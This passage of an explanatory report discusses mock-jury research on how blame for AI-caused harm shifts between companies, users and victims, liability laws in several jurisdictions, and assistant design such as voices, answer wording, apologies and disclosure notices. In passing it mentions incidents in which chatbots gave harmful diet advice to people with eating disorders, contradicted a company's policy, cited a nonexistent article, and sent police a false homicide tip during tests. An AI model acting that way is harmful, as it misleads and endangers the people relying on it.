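Juror A gave the AI's whole 15 percent share to the company behind it. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the victim's share from 10 to about 12 percent, the company's from 40 to about 47 percent and the user's from 35 to about 41 percent. Juror C gave the victim and the user even more than juror B did, and lowered the company's share from 40 to 30 percent even though there were 15 points to redistribute. Under a rule that deducts the victim's own fault, the victim could recover at most $90,000 from juror A's verdict and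 $75,000 from juror C's.

Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of blame away from the company "blame leakage", and they measure it against two standards. Under the first, the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as it did with juror A. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 cases in which a juror had blamed the AI (73 percent): to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. Under the second, raising everyone's share in proportion is neutral and only a shift beyond that counts as leakage, so blame leaked with juror C but not with juror B. By this standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 cases (27 percent), excluding two in which the AI had received all the fault and there were no other shares to scale.

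The choice between the standards depends on what an AI system resembles in law. If it is like an employee, the relevant rule is that American courts add an employee's whole share of the fault to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for 64 percent. If the AI is like a product, rules that make manufacturers pay for defects can have the same effect. The second standard divides the AI's share among the other wrongdoers in proportion to their fault, as courts usually do when one wrongdoer is bankrupt or immune.

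But an AI system differs from a bankrupt stranger because one of the remaining parties built it and offered it to the public. That favours the first standard for deciding who *ought* to pay. The second is better evidence of what jurors were doing, since someone like juror B may have wanted only to keep the ratios the same, not to spare the company. The 73 percent figure mixes the two standards, and on its own it makes jurors look more protective of companies than they were.

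The 27 percent counts only the cases in which blame moved away from the company, so it doesn't show that companies gained on average. Because every juror learned that the AI could not be at fault, it is unclear whether some changed their answers simply because they were thinking about the story a second time. Most jurors never blamed the AI, so the 26 cases are about 7 percent of all the judgments. In a real trial, nobody would first ask jurors for the AI's percentage. Without that question, they might be less likely to think of the AI as a culprit, or they might reason the same way without revealing it.

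Leakage of blame to the user resembles what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to an automated system takes more than their fair share of the responsibility. Leakage to the victim has a precedent in Valerie Hans's research on civil juries, which Nguyen and colleagues cite. Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of the people who had been injured.

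GenAIZ had no persona in any of the stories, so the study can't show whether a name and a personality would increase the leakage. If a persona led jurors to blame the AI more, as it did in Joo's experiments, there would be more blame to reassign, and some of it would probably reach victims and users. The scapegoat hypothesis would then be partly true, though indirectly, but nobody has tested this.

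### Jurors who see a mind in their own chatbots

At the end of the study, the jurors rated the AI systems they use every day on four sliders, two for agency (planning and self-control) and two for experience (pain and pleasure). Nguyen and colleagues then compared these ratings with the fault each juror had given GenAIZ.

The correlations were 0.12 for agency (likely range −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (−0.04 to 0.26). Both ranges include zero, so there may be no link. Even a moderate link is unlikely, because neither range reaches 0.30.

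But the sliders measured how jurors see their own chatbots, not how they saw GenAIZ. A juror may regard ChatGPT as just a search box and still think that a program which deletes files on its own initiative has something like a will. The ratings also varied little, because 66 percent of the jurors put both experience sliders at zero, and the two agency questions agreed with each other only moderately. The result is evidence that a general habit of anthropomorphizing AI does not make people much readier to find it at fault. Joo's correlations suggest that seeing a mind in a particular assistant might make them readier to do so.

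### Verdicts and money

American states have different rules for turning percentages of fault into damages, and under some of these rules a small change in a percentage can greatly change what a victim collects. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1 percent of the fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything owed from any one defendant who bears some fault, which matters when the other defendant cannot pay. Other versions of these rules set the threshold at about half of the fault.

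In the third part of the study, the researchers taught two-thirds of the jurors a rule with a cliff and the rest only rules without one. An on-screen calculator then turned their percentages into dollars as they typed. Ten of 258 verdicts (3.9 percent) crossed a cliff after the jurors learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) in the other group. None of the four rules had a reliable effect on its own, though together they raised the chance of a verdict on the victim's side of the cliff by about 4 percentage points.

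Some of the jurors who did cross a threshold ended up suspiciously close to it. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 to 51 percent, exactly the threshold, and explained the change by assuming something about Z Inc. that was not in the story. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American legislators could safely apply joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. With juror C's verdict, the author could then collect the full $75,000 from Z Inc., instead of $30,000, if the editor had no money. The proposal would not help victims who were themselves assigned the AI's share of the blame, which happened in 23 of the 97 cases with none of that share going to the user. It would also fail when jurors find the company blameless, because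 the rule applies only to defendants who bear some fault. The researchers acknowledge that it could burden and slow small developers.

### Rules that keep liability on companies

California has banned the argument that Air Canada seemed to be making. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), someone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It was largely a precaution, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. The committee cited Moffatt's case as an example of an attempt. A University of San Diego letter (2025) urging the governor to sign the bill described it as clarifying "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

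The opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and about the fault of "any other person or entity". A company can't blame its assistant in a California court, but it can still blame the user or the victim, the two parties to whom the mock jurors shifted the AI's share of the blame. The law also restricts only what defendants argue, and Nguyen and colleagues' jurors blamed the AI without any lawyer suggesting it.

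Colorado's rule covers how to divide fault, but only in discrimination cases. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), people can sue when automated technology materially influences a decision about matters such as a job, a home, a loan or health care, and the decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws. Courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to each developer and deployer. The bill does not let any of it pass to the person who sues, as some did in the mock jurors' verdicts, unless existing law already allows that. A company also cannot defend itself by saying that it used automated technology.

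A developer is liable under the section only if the deployer used the technology as the developer intended or advertised. Contracts that shift either company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other are generally void. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a court challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. A wrong answer about an airline refund would fall outside the section because the claim would not be about discrimination.

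The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, so the victim need not prove that the company was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues, who propose a similar rule for the United States, point out that when two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. No American state has enacted strict liability for AI products. The classic argument for strict liability comes from a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, in which a California judge reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

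Congress has proposals but no comparable law. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. The discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would likewise make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). "Third parties" would plausibly include the Philadelphia police, who received the false tip from Claude,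 but perhaps not a customer who followed an assistant's bad advice.

### Is anyone really to blame?

These rules decide who pays, but some philosophers doubt that anyone *deserves* the blame when a learning machine causes harm. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine because they control it, and that control requires being able to predict what it will do. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. On Matthias's account, they then lack the control that responsibility requires, and the machine is not a proper target of blame either, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

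The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned in *AB 316* (2025) that courts may struggle with unpredictable systems, because the usual rules depend on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. California's law only partly solves this problem. A company can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, and in many cases those would be nearly the same argument.

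One reply is that people and companies always remain answerable, because AI is only a tool. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr argues that people with clear interests, often corporate ones, build these systems, and that humanising them makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. This is a good reason to reject "the chatbot did it" as an excuse, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who also denied that the machine was responsible. It leaves open whether the people behind an unpredictable tool had enough control over it to deserve blame.

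A stronger reply is that, under the test Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors, a company has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sentence or action. Nobody at Cass could have known which diet tips Tessa would give Sharon Maxwell, but anyone who lets a chatbot for people with eating disorders generate its own answers can foresee that some will be about losing weight. On this view, people are to blame for releasing the system without enough testing or limits. Carro and Lagnado's participants apparently reasoned this way when they blamed the careless developer.

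Some of the gap remains. A developer might test a system thoroughly and limit it sensibly, and it could still cause a kind of harm that no reasonable person would have expected. On the path model this would be a blameless accident, like many harms that involve no AI. Strict liability would make the company pay for a defective product anyway, and employers already pay for some mistakes by workers they chose and supervised carefully. The victim would get compensation but might still want someone to blame, and a named assistant would be the most obvious candidate.

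## What should designers and companies do?

A company chooses what its assistant sounds like, how it words its answers and who apologises when an answer is wrong. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly for their effect on how people perceive, like or trust the assistant. None of the experiments below measured whether a design change makes people blame the maker more, so advice on that point rests on argument, even where tests support the rest of the case.

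### A chosen voice or a neutral one

UNESCO wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default. The simplest way to do that is to ask each customer to pick a voice, which adds one screen to set-up. This can be justified without an experiment, because the aim is only to stop companies from deciding for everyone that a helper is a woman. If most customers picked the female voice anyway, most assistants would still sound female.

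Picking a voice may also remind customers that the voice is a setting. Freire and colleagues review a similar proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who suggests that chatbots regularly prompt users to change the chatbot's personality traits, as players do with characters in role-playing games, so that users notice that someone designed the character. The idea could backfire. In a study they also describe, students spent a week in workshops programming Alexa, and afterwards saw it as more intelligent and felt closer to it. Programming an assistant takes far more involvement than choosing its voice, so the study is only a reason for caution.

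Companies that prefer a female voice can point to research, cited by Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) in *The design of neutrality*, in which people trusted female-sounding assistants more than male-sounding ones, particularly with instructions about medication. If that holds up, a female voice might help patients take the right pills, but the added trust would also make a wrong dose more dangerous. A company could also have a less respectable motive, which is to avoid blame. Reina and colleagues describe an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which people penalised male robots more harshly than female ones for a mistake in a simulated shop.

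A voice that sounds neither male nor female would, in theory, avoid the problem. In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) made one by adjusting the pitch and resonances of a single synthetic voice. Resonances are deeper in most men. In May and June 2020, 343 German speakers listened to an assistant called Kim, a unisex name in Germany. Kim answered a question about aeroplanes, love or penguins in a male, female or ambiguous voice. Listeners then rated the voice's gender from 1 (male) to 5 (female), where 3 meant "neither" or "I cannot judge".

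The ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the middle of the scale, but only 20 percent of listeners chose the midpoint. Of the rest, 46 percent of all listeners heard the voice as more or less male and 34 percent as more or less female. Listeners were hesitant, since only about a quarter chose one end of the scale or the other, compared with about 90 percent for the plainly male and female voices. Some of the 20 percent may have been unsure of the gender rather than hearing a neutral voice, because the midpoint covered both answers.

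Most people, then, do assign a gender to a neutral voice, though the results vary with the voice. Mooshammer and Etzrodt report that half of the 4,500 people who tested Q, a voice its makers designed to be gender-neutral, rated it as ambiguous, and the others split evenly between male and female. When another team gave the robot Pepper an ambiguous voice, 64 percent of 50 people thought it was male. In a further study, 20 percent of participants described Alexa as neutral or something else, despite its female name and default voice.

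An ambiguous voice might sound more female when it talks about a topic like love. Mooshammer and Etzrodt found that the assigned topic made no reliable difference, but that people who considered their topic feminine also tended to hear the voice as more female. They conclude that context influences how people hear the voice. The voice could also influence how people see the topic, since someone who hears a woman talking about penguins may start to think of penguins as a slightly feminine topic.

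They also tested whether a neutral voice seems less warm. Listeners rated Kim, again from 1 to 5, on traits stereotypically associated with women, such as friendliness, and on task-related traits stereotypically associated with men.

| Voice | Warmth-related traits | Task-related traits |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 2.47 | 3.25 |
| Ambiguous | 2.28 | 2.97 |
| Male | 2.05 | 3.21 |

The female voice seemed reliably warmer than the male one. The ambiguous voice fell between them without differing reliably from either, so any loss of warmth compared with a female voice is probably small. The ambiguous voice scored lowest on the task-related traits, but its gap from the female voice was only just significant (*p* = .040) and became weaker in a stricter analysis. A company that chose the ambiguous voice would therefore risk a small and uncertain drop in ratings, and most people would still hear the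 voice as slightly male or slightly female.

Offering several voices spreads stereotypes across them instead of removing them, and it brings in other social categories, such as race. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which listeners heard the newer Siri voices as Black or White in almost equal numbers, while they had mostly heard the older voices as White. The newer voices already evoked racial stereotypes.

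### Neutral faces

Reina and colleagues studied gender neutrality in faces instead of voices. They showed 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people nine computer-generated faces, three masculine, three feminine and three neutral. Participants rated how likeable and attractive each face was, how well it could lead and make decisions, how much affection and empathy it could show, and how much they would like to interact with it.

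The gender of the face did not reliably affect any of these ratings, so the neutral faces did not seem colder than the feminine ones. But the researchers had left out hair, makeup and clothing, and they suspect the remaining cues were too subtle to activate stereotypes. A company's avatar usually has hair and clothes, so it might produce a different result.

Even non-binary participants did not prefer a neutral face, and they rated every kind of face lower than the other participants did. Their interest in interacting with the avatars averaged 2.77 out of 7, compared with 4.20 among women and 4.52 among men. Reina and colleagues conclude that designers should offer a range of gender-diverse avatars that users can customise, and should involve people of different genders in the design. The experiment supports their doubts about neutral faces, but they argue for diverse and customisable avatars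 without having tested either.

On this evidence, a neutral option is worth including among the voices and faces users can choose, but a company that offers only a neutral assistant should not expect people to stop assigning it a gender. Nothing here suggests that a neutral assistant would lead users to blame the company instead of the assistant.

### The wording of an answer

Designers could change the text of an assistant's answers by removing claims to have thoughts and feelings, naming the company whose rules or services the answer describes, and citing the source. Suppose a customer of an invented shop, Brightwell, asks its assistant, Mia, about returning an opened mattress. The table applies the three changes to Mia's answer one after another.

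| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "I'm so sorry you're not sleeping! I think you can still send it back, because I give everyone 60 days. I feel sure you'll get a full refund." |
| Without claimed thoughts or feelings | "You can still send it back within 60 days of delivery and get a full refund." |
| Naming the company | "Brightwell accepts opened mattresses within 60 days of delivery and gives a full refund." |
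| Citing the source | "Brightwell accepts opened mattresses within 60 days of delivery and gives a full refund (returns policy, section 4)." |

The original is factually wrong because Brightwell, not Mia, gives the 60 days. Removing such claims is easy to justify on accuracy alone, whatever the effect on blame.

A complete ban on "I" is harder to justify. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o used first-person pronouns so much more often than other signs of personhood that the researchers counted them separately, to avoid hiding signs that might matter more. GPT-4o is no longer a recent model, but a ban would presumably still change many replies, probably for little benefit. Freire and colleagues report that when Cohn and colleagues replaced "the system" with "I", people did not see the software as more human-like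 overall.

Emotional language seems to matter somewhat more. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it identified itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Freire and colleagues recommend avoiding language that implies a human identity, felt emotions or personal opinions, especially where a wrong answer could do serious harm. They do not want designers to treat every use of "I" the same way. "I can't open that file" is short and clear, and few people would be misled by it.

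Deleting "I think" can make an answer sound too certain, because people also use the phrase to show that they are unsure. Mia's original answer was hesitant, but the shorter one states the same thing as a fact. Freire and colleagues suggest a banner that tells users when confidence in an answer is low and recommends checking it independently. They also warn that a model's own statements of confidence are not calibrated, so "I'm 90 percent sure" would be no improvement. A specific doubt, such as a note that the policy may exclude custom sizes, is more useful.

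When the wording names Brightwell, the customer knows who owes the refund and where to complain. It may not change whom people blame, since experiments on the grammar of sentences about AI have had mixed results. The drawback is that a wrong answer now sounds like official policy, so customers may rely on it more. A company might resist the change for that reason, although the Canadian tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case held Air Canada to its chatbot's answer without any such wording.

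The advice also suits some assistants better than others. Brightwell has a returns policy, so the sentence is true. A general chatbot answers questions on which its maker has no position, so "OpenAI recommends a low-salt diet" would attribute to the company a recommendation it hasn't made. For such answers, it would be more accurate to name the source, and to name the maker in a permanent notice on the screen.

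A citation lets the customer check the answer if it points to the right passage. Freire and colleagues caution that a link next to a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from the linked page. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the page it linked to. A company that adds citations should still accept responsibility for the answer, since most customers use an assistant so that they don't have to read the policy.

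### Who apologises, and for what

Chatbots apologise readily, and *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested which apologies people prefer. The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got a reservation time wrong because it ignored a time zone. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the third, it cited an academic article that did not exist.

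Participants repeatedly chose between two of three types of apology. The rote version was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory version added a cause, such as the time zone or biased training data, and the empathic version acknowledged harm the mistake might have caused Alice, such as wasted time. A correct answer followed every apology, and Alice always accepted it.

| Mistake | Preferred apology |
|---|---|
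| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Gender-biased career advice | Empathic; the other two did not differ reliably |
| Invented article | No reliable preference |

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, and about half of those who chose one said they appreciated the explanation. But in the career advice case, the chatbot traced its "biased assumption" to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. Across all the mistakes, about 12 percent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. Rote apologies were the least preferred overall, but 61 percent of the people who chose one liked its brevity, so a short apology is probably enough for a small mistake.

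Participants did not think chatbots were very responsible for what they do, rating chatbots' control over their own actions and responsibility for them at 2.53 out of 7 on average. In their explanations, about 39 percent said that a chatbot is only programmed code, and 31 percent pointed to the humans behind it.

Ashktorab and colleagues conclude from such comments that people distinguish between the code, the programmer and the company. Their published categories clearly separate the code from the humans, but they combine developers with users and have no separate entry for the company, so the evidence that ordinary users tell a programmer from a company is weak. If users do make this distinction, an apology that blames "a programming error" might lead them to blame an individual employee instead of the company that released the software.

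The chatbot apologised in its own name every time, so the experiment could not test what would happen if the apology blamed the code, the programmer or the company. Ashktorab and colleagues raise this question but leave it open.

According to Ashktorab and colleagues, an older study by Mahmood and colleagues, *Owning mistakes sincerely* (2022), found that people rated an AI assistant as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from an error when its apology took full blame and showed empathy than when it was insincere. Both studies favour an assistant that admits its mistake, though Ashktorab and colleagues add that an admission can lose its effect when the explanation sounds like an excuse. They also cite Kim and Song (2021), who found that human-like agents regained trust better when they attributed a mistake to themselves, while machine-like agents did so when they attributed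 it to circumstances.

A company that followed these findings would give its assistant a persona and have it accept the blame. That may be good for customer relations, but it gives users the impression that the assistant is at fault, which is what critics of personified assistants worry about. Robovie was also scripted to take responsibility for the score. All the apology studies measured trust, liking or preference. None measured how much people blamed the company after the assistant had apologised, so nobody knows whether the apology protects the company or only makes the conversation more pleasant.

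Another argument rests on what apologies are for. Ashktorab and colleagues describe the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which has twelve features. Among other things, whoever apologises must be responsible for the wrong and in a position to accept blame, must be sincere, and must commit to doing better. A company can pay for a mattress or promise a new testing procedure, but a chatbot cannot.

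It would therefore be more accurate for the assistant to correct the answer and state that it was wrong, and for the company to apologise for any loss, explain the cause and offer a remedy. After a mistake about the mattress, Mia's reply could read, "That answer was wrong, because the limit is 30 days. Brightwell apologises and will accept your mattress anyway." The shop must have authorised the second sentence, or the assistant would be making another unreliable promise. Companies may object that an apology could count against them in court. They may also find it absurd to apologise formally for every misread word, so it makes sense to reserve the company's apology for mistakes that cause the customer a loss. This recommendation rests on argument, but researchers could test it cheaply by changing only the name in the apology.

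### Notices and a route for complaints

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, roughly the companies that make AI systems, to design them so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It covers voice assistants and customer-service chatbots.

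In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains what counts as telling people they are talking to AI. A vague label such as "assistant", a line in the terms and conditions, or a statement that the system uses language models is not enough on its own. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Riskier uses, including health advice, financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions, are likely to need reminders. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. A chatbot like Tessa would probably have needed reminders under these rules.

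A company does not have to tell people they are dealing with AI if this is obvious. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. A human-sounding voice, a human profile picture and human-like writing all make it harder for a company to rely on the exception.

The notice tells users what they are dealing with, but not necessarily who is responsible for it. The guidelines go further for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking or sending messages. Designers must make these agents disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, partly so that someone can be held accountable for the consequences of their actions. Philadelphia is outside the EU, but if Anthropic had followed such a rule, the false homicide tip would have carried Anthropic's name, and the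 police could have contacted the company as soon as they found it.

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are narrower. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants. The rules therefore apply to an AI girlfriend but not to a shop's chatbot, even if the chatbot tells personal stories as though it were human.

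Providers of the covered services must inform users that they are dealing with AI. They must repeat this reminder when a user shows signs of dependence, and display a notice of the time spent after every two consecutive hours of use. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must also set up an easy way to complain or appeal, explain how they handle complaints and give deadlines for responding. The complaint process is the part most relevant to blame, because it lets angry users complain somewhere other than the chat window. The penalties are modest. Where no other law sets one, the highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to the Latham & Watkins summary, and it applies only to violations that have harmed someone's life or health.

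Two American states also regulate companion chatbots. New York requires operators to tell users at the start and every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human, according to Freire and colleagues. California requires a clear notice when a person could be misled, with regular reminders for minors.

A notice that an assistant is not a person can prevent deception without changing whom people blame. Freire and colleagues point out that people may keep responding to a system as if it were a person even when they know it is not. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors knew that GenAIZ was software, and some of them still blamed it.

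A notice meant to keep responsibility visible should therefore name the company and give a way to complain. Brightwell's might read, "Mia is Brightwell's AI system. Brightwell is responsible for its answers. Report a problem here." It would take up two lines on a screen or a few seconds in a phone call. The drawback for the company is that more people would complain. If a different company built the system, the notice should still name the one that offers it to customers, because customers have no contract with anyone else and cannot be expected to know who wrote the software.

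The same applies to reports after something has gone wrong. A useful incident report would name the company that ran the system and describe the instructions the company gave it, what the system did, and who will handle claims. Anthropic's report on its tests covered much of this. Nobody has tested whether naming the company in notices or reports changes blame, so this advice also rests on argument. It is still worth following even if blame doesn't change, because customers need to know whom to contact.

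### What a persona is good for

Designers have good reasons to keep some human-like features. Spoken conversation helps people who cannot see a screen or use a keyboard, and a name is a convenient way to activate a smart speaker. Freire and colleagues accept that human-like cues can make software easier and more comfortable to use, and that removing them all may be neither feasible nor desirable. They cite Pavone and colleagues, who recommend that companies be open about using AI in customer service while keeping a friendly tone and a simple avatar. A service assistant could then keep its name and polite manner and have a button that explains what it is.

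Comfort is a weaker argument than accessibility, because it can lead people to trust an assistant more than they should. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that participants trusted automation more after using a chatbot than before. The researchers attribute this partly to the chatbot's human-like qualities, which they warn also encourage misplaced trust. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effect of using a chatbot that worked well.

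Freire and colleagues propose that human-like cues should go no further than a system needs to do its job in its setting. The rule leaves room for judgment, and marketing departments will be tempted to count sales as part of the job, but it settles the easier cases. A natural voice is justified for a customer who cannot read the screen, and a friendly greeting does little harm when the question is about opening hours. The same friendliness needs more care in a chatbot that gives medical advice, where people may mistake it for understanding. The rule would also exclude the remarks that Woolworths' assistant Olive made about its mother, since customers did not need them to order groceries.
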